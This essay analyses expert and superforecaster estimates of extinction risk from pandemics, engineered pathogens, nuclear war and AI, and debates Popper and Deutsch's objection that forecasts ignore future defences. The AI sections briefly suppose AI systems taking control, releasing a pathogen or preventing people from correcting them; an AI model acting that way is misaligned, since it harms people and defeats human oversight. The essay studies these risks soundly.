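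The teams most often put the historical base rate of such events at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, though they disagreed about which centuries and epidemics to count. Over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, that rate gives a probability of 20% to 24%. The median forecasts were much lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biorisk experts.

To compare these answers with the base rate, we can find the constant yearly rate h that would produce a probability P over 78 years:

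h = −ln(1 − P) / 78

This comes to 0.047% a year for the superforecasters, about a seventh of the usual base rate, and 0.11% a year for the experts, about a third of it.

Forecasters who went below the base rate most often cited progress in medicine and in other technology for responding to outbreaks. One team wrote that modern medicine had already made infectious diseases far less deadly and would probably continue to do so. It expected faster vaccine development to make pandemics milder and easier to control. According to Williams, most forecasters thought technology would provide more ways to fight disease. They also considered changes that could raise the risk, including a warmer climate, changing land use, faster travel and older populations.

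These forecasters did consider future medicine, but it's hard to tell how much they allowed for it. The historical rate covers centuries without antibiotics or vaccines, so correcting for existing medicine alone would lower it a long way. Apart from medicine, one team argued that many of the worst epidemics struck populations that had never been exposed to the disease, as when smallpox reached the Americas, and that in a connected world a similar death toll would require a pathogen new to everyone.

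One forecaster might think that existing medicine has cut the rate to 0.047% a year and that nothing will improve after that. Another might think that today's rate is 0.1% a year and that new inventions will halve it about every 31 years. Both would answer the tournament's question with 3.63%, although the second estimate depends heavily on future technology and the first doesn't depend on it at all.

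The choice of base rate also makes it harder to tell whether forecasters adjusted the historical rate. The teams' base rates ranged from about 0.1% to 0.5% a year, and the lowest gives 7.5% by 2100. The median expert could have reached about 8% just by choosing a low rate. The superforecasters' median is about half that 7.5%, so it's safer to conclude that most of them made an adjustment.

### Engineered pathogens

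For engineered pathogens, by contrast, the superforecasters gave a 4% chance that one would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the biorisk experts gave 10.25%, although nothing like this has ever happened. Most teams used a base rate of zero for most of the questions about biological weapons. The exception was the question about state attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, for which they could cite Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War.

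The forecasters who put the risk above zero were mostly thinking about technology. Most teams expected that making or altering pathogens would become easier, so more people could create a dangerous one. Several forecasters also thought that creating such pathogens would be easier than defending against them. Others doubted that anyone could soon make one that was both deadly and transmissible enough. Many questioned why a government or terrorist group would want a weapon it couldn't aim, although some replied that new techniques might make targeting possible.

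A forecast can reasonably be above zero when the base rate is zero, even if technology stays the same. Laboratories could already alter pathogens in 2022, and a short record without a disaster can't rule out a small yearly risk. The 4% may therefore include some danger from existing laboratories as well as future ones.

The yearly rates that Clancy calculated from the experts' answers rise after 2030 and fall sharply after 2050. This suggests that the experts expected good defences to arrive later in the century. But they may have produced this pattern accidentally by adding too little to their 2050 answers when they estimated the risk for 2100.

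The experts' answers to related questions are hard to reconcile. They forecast a median of zero biological weapons attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, whether by states or by anyone else. Yet Clancy's rates imply that they saw about an 8% chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity, at least 80 million people, by the same date.

Accidents could explain part of the difference. The median biorisk expert expected 0.5 laboratory escapes by 2050 that would kill more than 1,000 people. Williams suggests that the experts may also have been thinking of routes the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen, or that they hadn't connected their overall estimates to the specific ways a pandemic might start. If they hadn't made that connection, their overall estimates are general impressions of the danger and probably don't account carefully for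 particular inventions.

There is even less evidence about the extinction forecasts. The organisers worried that discussing how a pathogen could kill everyone might spread dangerous ideas, so they put these questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament and didn't ask for written reasons. Between the surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell roughly tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. We don't know why the superforecasters changed their estimates, or whether future vaccines were a factor.

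### Nuclear weapons

We can test whether the participants assumed a constant risk from nuclear weapons by calculating a separate yearly rate for each period between the dates in the questions. If P₁ is the probability of disaster by the start of a period, P₂ the probability by its end and n its length in years, the rate is

h = ln[(1 − P₁) / (1 − P₂)] / n

The superforecasters gave nuclear extinction a probability of 0.001% by 2030, 0.01% by 2050 and 0.074% by 2100. These figures imply an average risk of about 0.00013% a year over the eight years to 2030 and about 0.0013% a year from 2050 to 2100, which is ten times as high.

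The next table shows the same calculation for the other forecasts. Rates are yearly, and "catastrophe" means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Forecast | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear extinction, superforecasters | 0.00013% | 0.00045% | 0.0013% |
| Nuclear extinction, nuclear experts | 0.0025% | 0.005% | 0.0086% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.063% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
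| Nuclear catastrophe, nuclear experts | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.098% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.000013% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.0013% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Extinction from asteroids and similar causes, superforecasters | 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 0.00006% |

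The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, which implies a yearly risk that is nearly constant until mid-century and lower afterwards. Someone who held these views and also shared the group's forecasts of extinction from nuclear war would expect about 1 in 500 nuclear catastrophes before 2030 to end in extinction, and about 1 in 35 after 2050. The nuclear experts' answers imply a proportionally smaller rise, from about 1 in 50 to about 1 in 11.

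Forecasters would produce this pattern if they expected wars to become more destructive but not more frequent, which larger arsenals or deadlier weapons could cause. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters predicted more warheads and more nuclear-armed states than the experts did. This may be why the extinction rate they forecast rises more steeply.

But the written rationales hardly support this explanation, since they deal mainly with the past and with existing weapons. Teams argued over whether the base rate should count Hiroshima and Nagasaki, how close the Cold War's near misses came to disaster, and how severe a nuclear winter (global cooling caused by soot from burning cities) would be. Those who doubted extinction pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that people live on remote islands. The institute's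 summary mentions the effect of advanced AI on nuclear risk only as an additional source of uncertainty.

The historical record also did little to constrain the forecasts. Some of the forecasters who chose a base rate of zero used the rule of three, under which an event that hasn't happened in n years probably has a yearly rate no higher than 3/n. After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, that limit is 3.9% a year, about 60 times the rate implied by the superforecasters' answer for 2030. A forecaster could expect the danger to rise, fall or stay the same and still stay well below that limit.

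Another possible explanation for the tenfold rise is that people handle tiny probabilities badly. The organisers also surveyed 478 college graduates, whose median for nuclear extinction was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Read literally, these medians imply no risk between 2030 and 2050, presumably because respondents rounded to whole percentages.

In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 5%. The organisers then showed the same people the known probabilities of some rare events, and the median fell to 1 in 15 million. When the organisers later removed the lowest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest remaining one. Karger said in 2024 that nobody had yet tried this on the superforecasters or experts. Both groups have more practice with probabilities, so the effect on them may well be smaller.

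The superforecasters' probabilities for asteroids and similar causes are even smaller than the nuclear ones, yet they imply an almost constant yearly rate, as they should if the hazard isn't changing. So the superforecasters were able to spread a tiny risk evenly over the century when they thought it was steady. But their estimates of catastrophe from the same causes imply a rate that roughly doubles for no obvious physical reason. A twofold change in one of these rates may therefore mean nothing, and the nuclear experts' rise of about three and a half times is only weak evidence. The superforecasters' tenfold rise is harder to dismiss, because rounding could produce it from a constant rate only if their answer for 2030 were more than seven times too low.

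### AI

The AI forecasts clearly show that participants expected technology to change. The superforecasters' implied rate of AI extinction is more than 500 times higher after 2050 than before 2030. The exact multiple is unreliable because their answer for 2030 was so small (0.0001%, or one in a million), but the rate after 2050 is also almost five times the rate between 2030 and 2050.

The AI experts' rate instead rises about twentyfold after 2030 and then falls by more than a quarter after 2050. They may have expected the most dangerous years to come while advanced AI is new, with better safeguards later. The rates of AI and nuclear catastrophe also fall after 2050 in both groups. I would not read much into declines of this size, because they would also appear if forecasters simply failed to add enough risk for the extra fifty years.

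The teams gave reasons for their forecasts of extinction from AI, though not from a pathogen, and these reasons mention both protective and dangerous technology. Teams with lower forecasts argued that research on AI safety would keep growing, that AI systems might help with it, and that people would fight back. One team thought AI could help someone design a targeted biological weapon but "may also make countermeasures easier", although producing enough vaccine would take time. Teams with higher forecasts mentioned nanobots and new pathogens. At least a few forecasters deliberately counted dangers they couldn't describe. When faced with the objection that killing everybody would be extremely difficult, some members of one team replied that advanced AI could develop "technologies not currently contemplated".

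A survey after the tournament shows that the estimates depend strongly on forecasts of AI progress. Participants estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. The median among the 78 superforecasters who answered was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without the assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6% with the assumption.

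A superforecaster who held both median views could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance. At a 50% chance, that scenario alone would contribute 0.5%, more than her total. Yet the median superforecaster expected an "advanced" AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2060. The two definitions differ, and a forecaster could expect very capable systems without expecting them to replace human labour cheaply. The superforecasters also gave only a 2% to 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, while the AI experts gave 25%.

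The superforecasters' low estimate for AI may therefore come more from doubts about how far the technology will change the world than from confidence in future safeguards. They last revised their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so their views on the pace of AI progress are now four years old.

### The unexplained remainder

Participants estimated the total risk of extinction separately, so we can compare it with the sum of the causes in the first table. For the superforecasters, the causes add up to about 0.47% and the total is 1%, which leaves about 0.53 percentage points, or more than half of the total. For the experts, the causes add up to about 4.6% and the total is 6%, which leaves about 1.4 percentage points, or roughly a quarter.

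The remainder would include known hazards that aren't in the table, such as climate change, so it isn't an estimate of unforeseen risk alone. Participants may well have included some unforeseen risk, since the question covered extinction from any source.

Medians create a more serious problem, because the medians for each cause don't have to add up to the median total. Suppose three forecasters each put the total risk at 1%, but one attributes all of it to AI, another to nuclear war and the third to pathogens. The median for each cause is zero, because two of the three forecasters gave it no probability, while the median total is 1%. The whole 1% is left unexplained, even though none of them believes in any unforeseen risk. The real superforecasters surely disagreed less neatly, but any similar disagreement about which hazard matters most would make the unexplained remainder larger.

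The numbers also come from different questions and people. The pathogen estimates are from the survey after the tournament, and the experts' total is a median across all fields, while their figure for each cause comes from specialists in that cause. A superforecaster who thought the total was 0.6% might well have written 1%, and if enough did, rounding would account for most of the remainder.

The estimates of catastrophe give another reason for doubt. The superforecasters' medians for catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% from AI, 4% from nuclear weapons, 1.8% from pathogens and 0.05% from other natural causes. These add up to about 8%, which leaves only about an eighth of their median total of 9.05% unexplained. If we took the remainders for both extinction and catastrophe literally, about half of the catastrophes from unlisted causes would end in extinction, compared with about 6% of those from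 listed causes. I think the extinction remainder is probably partly an effect of adding medians, though someone could argue that unlisted causes would be deadlier because people are least prepared for a danger nobody has imagined.

The timing doesn't fit the unforeseen-risk reading very well either. Excluding pathogens, for which the surveys give no forecasts for earlier dates, the superforecasters' unexplained extinction risk is about 0.001% a year before 2030, 0.012% from then to 2050 and 0.006% afterwards. If this remainder came mainly from technologies that nobody had yet described, we might expect the rate to keep rising, because there would be more of them by 2080 than by 2040, but it halves after 2050. This doesn't rule out the unforeseen-risk reading, because forecasters could have expected defences to improve later in the century. To separate unforeseen risks from the effects of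 rounding and disagreement, the organisers would need each participant's own estimate of the risk from causes outside the list.

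## The objection that estimates leave out defences not yet invented

Many forecasters in the tournament put the risk from natural pandemics below its historical rate because they expected medicine to keep improving. Some critics of long-run forecasting, most of them followers of the philosopher Karl Popper, doubt that anyone can make this kind of allowance properly. The best defences of 2090 may be ones that nobody today can describe. Set out as an argument, their objection has four steps:

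1. Whether a danger kills us depends partly on what people learn before it strikes.
2. Nobody can know in advance what people will learn.
3. Forecasters can picture today's dangers but not tomorrow's remedies.
4. Their estimates of extinction risk over a century are therefore too high.

Popper argued for the first two steps. The physicist David Deutsch added the third, along with the idea that long-run forecasts tend to be too pessimistic.

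### Popper's argument and Deutsch's addition

Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against the belief that social scientists can discover laws or trends that determine the course of history, as many Marxists thought they had. The machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani quotes Popper's argument in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* and uses it against longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future should be a leading moral priority.

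The argument's premises are that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. If both are true, nobody can predict the future course of history, so there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and the historicists' main aim is mistaken.

Popper thought the second statement was decisive and convincing in itself: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. Popper later published a fuller proof and credited its technique to the mathematician Alan Turing.

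Popper acknowledged that his argument rules out historical predictions only so far as new knowledge could affect the outcome, and that economists can still predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. If discoveries are unforeseeable, a forecast that ignores them could overstate or understate the risk, so his argument does not imply that the future will be safer than people expect.

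Deutsch argues that the errors are mostly in the same direction. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he distinguishes prediction, which draws conclusions from good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. Astronomers can predict how often objects from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth because they understand how those objects move. But in Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch said that a forecaster in 1900 could not have predicted how people would produce energy later in the century. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew it could lead to a source of power. According to the book, people at the time had never thought of nuclear power, so they didn't consider it unlikely.

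In a passage that Zender quotes, Deutsch writes that trying to know the unknowable "creates a bias towards pessimism". People imagine the future using the knowledge they have, which includes their problems but not the eventual solutions. His clearest example is the "Malthusian prophetic fallacy", from *The Bright Side*, an extract from the same book. People can calculate how much food and energy an extra person will need to live at present-day standards, but they can't know what that person will discover, so the calculation includes the person's needs and leaves out their contribution.

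### Deutsch and Rees on civilisation's chances

Deutsch criticises, among others, the astronomer Martin Rees, who published *Our Final Century* in 2003. *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, Tickell's review of the book, quotes Rees as saying that the odds are "no better than 50-50" that our present civilisation will survive the century. Deutsch regards this as prophecy. Someone who plays Russian roulette can calculate her chances because she knows how many chambers the gun has and how many hold a bullet. Deutsch thinks nobody can do that for civilisation, because its fate depends on ideas that people have yet to create.

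Rees, however, was estimating the risk of a major setback, not of extinction. When the magazine Vision asked him, in *Our Fragile Future*, whether he was predicting the end of the world, he said no, and that he meant a 50% chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. Fifteen years after the book, he told Undark, in *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future*, that our species was very unlikely to die out, though we would be lucky to avoid major setbacks. A critic who cites his 50-50 as an inflated estimate of extinction risk is therefore misreading it.

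Deutsch and Rees debated the future in 2015. According to a summary of their debate, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, Deutsch argued that all problems come from a lack of knowledge, while Rees was optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics. Rees could accept that somebody will invent an excellent defence against engineered pathogens and still doubt that governments will pay for it.

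Deutsch would reply that people can learn to govern better too. He told Walker that the knowledge that shapes the future is moral and political as well as scientific. If "knowledge" is this broad, our survival obviously depends on what people will learn. But the missing defences then include wiser governments, and a forecaster who doubts that these will arrive in time is disagreeing with Deutsch about politics, not overlooking an invention.

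### Whether an unknowable probability can be too high

Deutsch's strongest claim is that no probability is meaningful here. Zender quotes him as writing that no good explanation "can predict the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect it. Deutsch also makes a weaker claim, that the probabilities people give are too high.

The strong claim undermines the weak one. An estimate can be too high only if a lower number would be better, and under the strong claim no number is better than any other. Walker asked Deutsch whether we should use estimates such as Ord's 1 in 6 to decide which existential risks to address. Deutsch said "absolutely not", except where a good explanation supplies the probability, as it does for some asteroids. On this view, 1 in 6,000 is as meaningless as 1 in 6, so the strong claim doesn't allow readers to conclude that the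 danger must be small.

A writer can take extinction seriously without giving odds. Rees (2014) recalls a 1902 lecture in which H. G. Wells warned that nobody could show why some disaster should not end the human story. Deutsch also gives no odds when he calls for faster work on asteroid defences and on countermeasures against artificial pandemics.

A defender of the weak claim might appeal to the record of past forecasts instead. Suppose forecasters gave each of many disasters a 50% chance, and only a tenth of them happened. That would show a bias towards pessimism. But anyone who uses this record to criticise the next such forecast can also use it to lower the forecast to perhaps 10%, which is still a probability estimate.

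The defender could also criticise only the method, without claiming anything about the true probability. A forecaster who counts known dangers but not future defences has left something out. However, this criticism applies only to fixed-technology estimates, which leave out future dangers too.

A forecaster who expects new defences to be invented should include them in her estimate. If she puts a risk at 10% before accounting for them, and expects them to halve it, her estimate should be 5%. Once she has lowered the figure, a critic can't use the same defences as a reason to halve it again.

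Ord's 1 in 6 already includes an allowance of roughly this kind. Walker mentioned this to Deutsch, who did not change his answer, as we would expect, because he rejects estimating such risks at all. A Popperian can fairly say that any allowance for defences nobody can conceive of is a guess, but making no allowance is in effect a guess that they will contribute nothing.

Masrani expects longtermists to fall back on expected values, which weight each outcome by its probability. He thinks this only makes prophecy look scientific. Ben Chugg, who has criticised longtermism alongside him, imagines one person who believes AI safety work will cut existential risk by 5% and another who believes it will cut it by 10⁻¹⁹%. Chugg sees no way to decide between them, and he doesn't think asking experts helps, because they have no data on the question either.

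One reply to Chugg is that we can check each person's past forecasts against what happened. This would expose somebody who is wildly overconfident, but it may not settle disagreements between competent people. For example, the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely about extinction from AI despite having similar records on shorter-run questions. Chugg is right that we can't tell from those records which group to believe about 2100.

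Chugg expects that people who gave up longtermism would still work to reduce the threats of nuclear war and pandemics, since those problems already exist, and he doesn't conclude that the dangers are negligible. His argument supports being suspicious of precise figures but doesn't justify replacing them with low ones.

### Expecting a discovery without knowing its content

Popper's second statement is true of a discovery's content, which a forecaster rarely needs. To estimate the risk from a new virus in 2060, she needs to know how soon a vaccine is likely to be ready and how well it is likely to work, but she doesn't need to know its formula.

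One of Deutsch's own examples shows people planning in this way. In 1962 President Kennedy said that the Moon rocket would need new metal alloys, "some of which have not yet been invented". The engineers didn't know how to make these alloys, but they knew what the alloys had to withstand and expected somebody to invent them. Deutsch agrees that rational people expected the mission to succeed, but he denies that this was a judgement of probability, because success depended on unknown solutions to partly unknown problems. It's hard to see how this distinction would matter to a politician deciding how much to spend, since she would presumably have voted for less money if she had thought that the alloys would probably never exist.

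The chemist William Crookes made an even clearer forecast of this kind. In 1898 he warned that the world's demand for wheat would outgrow the supply within a few decades, and said that chemists could prevent the shortage by learning to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. He expected them to use electricity, but the process that succeeded on a large scale, which Fritz Haber demonstrated about ten years later, combined nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure. Crookes still foresaw what kind of discovery would be needed and roughly what it would do.

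Forecasters can do this only for kinds of discovery they already recognise. A doctor in 1900 could have expected better vaccines, because vaccines already existed, but not that anyone would look for new pathogens by reading genetic material in waste water. Popper's point therefore still holds for entirely new kinds of remedy. Forecasters can use formal methods to set aside some probability for possibilities nobody has listed.

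Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a related objection, which Masrani sets out at length. Climate policy also depends on future inventions and political choices, but few people conclude that planning for 2100 is pointless. Daniel thinks forecasting AI is the same kind of problem as forecasting the climate, though harder.

Masrani answers that climate forecasts differ from AI forecasts because they rely on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, rather than on trends, which stop. If a child is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at two, nobody should expect a fifty-foot adult. He thinks people make the same mistake when they predict superhuman AI by extrapolating the growth of computing power.

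The warning about trends is sound, but the contrast with climate is weaker than Masrani suggests. We can use physical laws to predict how much the Earth will warm for a given quantity of greenhouse gas, but not how much gas people will emit in 2080, which depends on batteries, reactors and elections. Masrani himself concedes much of the difference between climate and AI when, following the statistician Nate Silver, he describes many climate predictions that run eighty or a hundred years ahead as basically meaningless.

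A forecaster can also allow for the chance that a trend will stop. Masrani gives the arrival of artificial general intelligence within fifty years as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. Yet even the AI sceptics described earlier thought that AI would very probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100. They might be wrong, but they weren't assuming that a trend must continue.

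### Whether dangers are easier to imagine than remedies

Remedies are probably harder to foresee than problems, because people usually look for a solution only after they have noticed a problem. As a result, at any moment they can name more problems than solutions.

Deutsch adds a reason to expect that a defence will be found, which he illustrates with an old story. A prisoner condemned to death gains a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. In that year he might escape, invent a trick that makes the horse seem to talk, persuade the king to repeal the law, or think of something nobody has thought of yet. Each may be unlikely, but he needs only one to work. If there were a hundred independent ways out, each with a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

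The same arithmetic applies to dangers. If there were a hundred independent ways for humanity to die out, each with a 2% chance of happening, there would be an 87% chance of at least one happening. The story favours optimism only because the prisoner already faces certain death, so a surprise can hardly make things worse for him. A surprise could harm humanity, which doesn't face certain death.

Chugg argues that nobody can know what problems the future will hold, because those problems will depend on solutions not yet found. On his view, forecasters miss future dangers as well as future remedies, just as people in 1900 could not foresee nuclear weapons. An estimate that omits both could be too high or too low.

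Deutsch's energy example also shows, perhaps unintentionally, that knowing about a future invention can make a forecast too optimistic. He asked Walker to suppose that the forecaster of 1900 had known about nuclear power. The forecaster might then have predicted that people would burn much less fossil fuel by the middle of the century, so that the climate would not warm. He would have been wrong, because he could not also have foreseen an environmental movement that would turn people against nuclear energy.

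In the same interview, Deutsch said that nineteenth-century writers who speculated about the future were more likely to overestimate progress than to underestimate it. He blames the later pessimism on a change in the intellectual climate. But the earlier writers also imagined the future using the knowledge of their own time. If they were mostly too optimistic, that method doesn't always lead to pessimism.

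Deutsch explains why he expects new knowledge to protect us on balance in a reply to Nick Bostrom, who compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and a black ball is a technology that destroys civilisation. Bostrom argues that if people keep drawing, they will probably draw a black ball eventually. Deutsch answers that each white ball also removes some of the black ones, because a society that understands the world better, and especially its fundamental laws, can protect itself from dangers it has never met.

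His evidence is historical. Every other human species has died out, and earlier civilisations collapsed when a little more knowledge of hygiene or irrigation would have saved them. He told Walker that none of them collapsed because it had too much science. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a ten-kilometre asteroid would once have wiped us out but would now only mean higher taxes.

This record is good evidence that ignorance is dangerous but much weaker evidence that advanced science is safe, because only one civilisation has ever been able to build nuclear weapons or redesign viruses, and it has had nuclear weapons for only about eighty years. Deutsch concedes part of this. He told Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that nothing guarantees our survival, and told Patel that the next invention could be one that destroys civilisation.

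The reply about the urn also fits badly with his strong claim. When Deutsch says that new knowledge will remove more dangers than it creates, he is making a general forecast about discoveries nobody has made. He could defend it as a conclusion from a good explanation, since basic science has far more uses than any single weapon. That seems a reasonable conjecture. But if he can use such an explanation to expect more protection than danger, other forecasters can use their own to expect the opposite. When Patel asked the economist Tyler Cowen about Deutsch's optimism, Cowen replied that destroying things is much cheaper than building them.

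### Forecasts of famine

The best-known forecasts that failed because they underestimated progress were about food. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, while farmers could at best increase the food supply by the same fixed amount in that time. At these rates, after 225 years the population would be 512 times as large and the food supply 10 times as large. He concluded that hunger and poverty would keep holding the population down.

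By 2023, the end of the 225 years Malthus had considered, the world's population had grown roughly eightfold, and most people ate better than their ancestors had. He had not foreseen modern fertilisers and crops, or that birth rates would fall as people became richer.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency measures. Famines that decade killed far fewer people. According to a summary that Masrani quotes, the economist Julian Simon and the statistician Hans Rosling objected that the forecast assumed endless exponential population growth and no technological or social progress.

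Ehrlich's mistake supports Deutsch's argument less than it first appears to. Farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting new high-yield wheat when the book came out in 1968. So people could already describe the remedy, and Ehrlich's error was to expect too little from it. A forecaster can avoid this error by asking what existing inventions will do once they spread, without having to predict future ones.

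Masrani also cites *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used computer simulations to project a sudden decline in population and industry if growth trends continued unchanged. *The Limits to Growth* also said that people could alter those trends. Its projection is close to the conditional kind of prediction that Popper allowed. In Masrani's account, the limits were due to become evident by 2072, so the forecast can't yet be counted as a failure.

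These cases are a reason to distrust forecasts that project a shortage decades ahead but assume today's technology. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Horgan reports that Deutsch called worries about overpopulation and resource depletion "fundamentally flawed". The lesson of these cases applies less well to extinction, partly because people can look back on extinction forecasts only if those forecasts failed. We could therefore learn little about the risk from a long list of failures.

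The timing of the remedy also matters far more for extinction than for famine. Famine usually develops over months or years, and governments can see it coming from rising prices, which also reward anyone who can grow more. A better crop that arrives ten years late still feeds everyone alive by then, but a defence against extinction saves nobody if it arrives even a day late. Deutsch accepts that timing matters when he writes that we fail because we "did not know enough, in time".

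A simple model shows how quickly a remedy would have to come. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction from some hazard is h, and that each year there is a chance r that somebody introduces a defence that removes the hazard completely. The probability that extinction comes first, within T years, is approximately

P = [h / (h + r)] × [1 − exp(−(h + r)T)]

With a risk of 0.1% a year and no defence, the probability over a century is 9.5%. If r is 2% a year, so that the average wait for the defence is 50 years, the probability is still 4.2%. The average wait would have to be about ten years to bring it down to 1%. These figures assume that the defence removes the risk completely once it arrives, which real defences rarely do. Even on that assumption, much of the risk remains if the defence takes decades to arrive.

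How much time people would have to develop a defence after a disaster began depends on the hazard. A pandemic may spread for months before it reaches everyone, which could be long enough for some defences. Nuclear missiles arrive within an hour, so any defence against them must already be working, though survivors could still look for new ways to grow food in the cold years afterwards. People might notice and respond if AI systems took control gradually, but a safety method would be useless if it were discovered only after the systems could prevent people from correcting them.

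Deutsch allows that the order of discoveries matters. Patel asked him about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous in order to learn how to stop them. Deutsch was suspicious of a general halt, but he called this a problem of scheduling and thought it might be reasonable to research more secure laboratories first.

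## The counter-argument that unforeseen technologies also create dangers

Deutsch argues that long-run forecasts lean towards pessimism because forecasters can't foresee remedies, but they can't foresee every danger either. In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. He thinks they would have missed most of the risks in his book, especially the ones that people create. Dickens (2020) quotes this passage in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* and argues that anyone who looks only at known risks may substantially underestimate the total.

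### What a list from 1930 would have missed

Nuclear weapons would not have been on the list, because physicists discovered fission only in 1938. AI would have been missing too, because nobody had yet invented the computer, and scientists didn't seriously discuss intelligent machines until the 1950s. The list would also have lacked engineered pandemics, since Ord dates the first demonstration of genetic engineering to the 1960s. The idea that people could warm the planet goes back to 1896, but it became widely accepted as a danger only in the 1980s.

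A forecaster in 1930 who added up the risks she knew about would have left out AI and engineered pandemics, which made up most of Ord's 1 in 6 estimate ninety years later. She would also have left out many defences, such as gene sequencing and nearly all antibiotics, so her total could have been too high or too low. Humanity has survived almost the whole century she was forecasting, but that doesn't show which, because it would probably have survived even if the risk had been 10%.

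People can also overlook a danger in a technology they already have. The United States built and used nuclear weapons in 1945, but scientists described nuclear winter only in 1982 and 1983. Governments built up arsenals for almost forty years without knowing about nuclear winter, which may be the most plausible way for a nuclear war to threaten people far from the explosions.

Earlier estimates that missed this mechanism weren't necessarily too low. Bostrom repeats a report that the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957, thought it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and everyone would die in it. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had feared it might ignite the atmosphere, which turned out to be physically impossible. Aird, commenting on Dickens's essay, points out that such false alarms are evidence too, because they suggest some newly discovered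 dangers will turn out to be minor.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that even before anyone had found the right mechanism, it was reasonable to think nuclear weapons might end humanity. A forecaster in 1950 who gave a single figure for the risk of extinction from nuclear war by any mechanism would already have covered nuclear winter, which was not yet known.

### Dickens's extrapolation

Dickens looks for a trend in the known risks and extends it to the unknown ones. His argument has five steps:

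1. Natural hazards, which have existed throughout history, pose little risk.
2. Hazards that emerged in the twentieth century pose more.
3. Hazards that today's technology can't yet produce, but that may become possible within a century, pose the most.
4. Technology will keep advancing, and this pattern will continue.
5. The worst dangers may therefore be ones that nobody has discovered.

Ord's figures fit the first three steps. He puts the combined risk from natural hazards at about 0.02% over the century. The combined risk is 0.3% for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 13% for AI and engineered pandemics.

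The first step has the best support, because humans have survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries. The second and third rely on Ord's personal judgement, so the trend reflects one forecaster's opinions rather than a record of disasters. Anyone who shares Thorstad's doubts about the 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics will see a weaker trend.

Dickens also describes the trend in two ways. Sometimes he says a risk tends to be larger if people *discovered* it recently, and sometimes if new technology *created* it. These descriptions can conflict, as they do for asteroids. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and concluded only in 1980 that an impact could cause a mass extinction. By date of discovery, the risk from asteroids is newer than the risk from AI, yet Ord puts it at one in a million. The argument therefore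 works better as a claim about new technology than about new discoveries.

The fourth step is the most speculative because it extends a pattern from three groups to a fourth that nobody has seen. Dickens calls this a "naive extrapolation" and is no more than 50% confident in his core argument. He also acknowledges that beneficial technologies might advance faster than harmful ones.

If he is right, the effect on the hazard rate depends on the kind of danger people have missed. An unnoticed danger in existing technology, like nuclear winter before 1982, would make today's rate higher than we think, whereas a danger from a future invention would not affect today's rate but could raise the rate in 2070.

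### Published figures for unforeseen risks

Very few forecasters have put a number on unforeseen risks. Ord gives 1 in 30 for the century. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), gave 0.1% for "unknown consequences", also over a century. The table compares these estimates with their figures for some known hazards, which Dickens collected.

| Hazard | Ord, 2020 | Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 |
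|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0% to 10% |
| Engineered pandemics (Ord) or synthetic biology (Pamlin and Armstrong) | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Asteroids | 0.0001% | 0.00013% |
| Unforeseen | 3.3% | 0.1% |

The two sources nearly agree about asteroids, but Ord's figure for unforeseen risks is 33 times Pamlin and Armstrong's. Pamlin and Armstrong nevertheless give these risks a larger share of the total if we leave out AI, for which they gave only a range. Unforeseen risks then account for about three quarters of the sum of their figures and a little over a third of Ord's.

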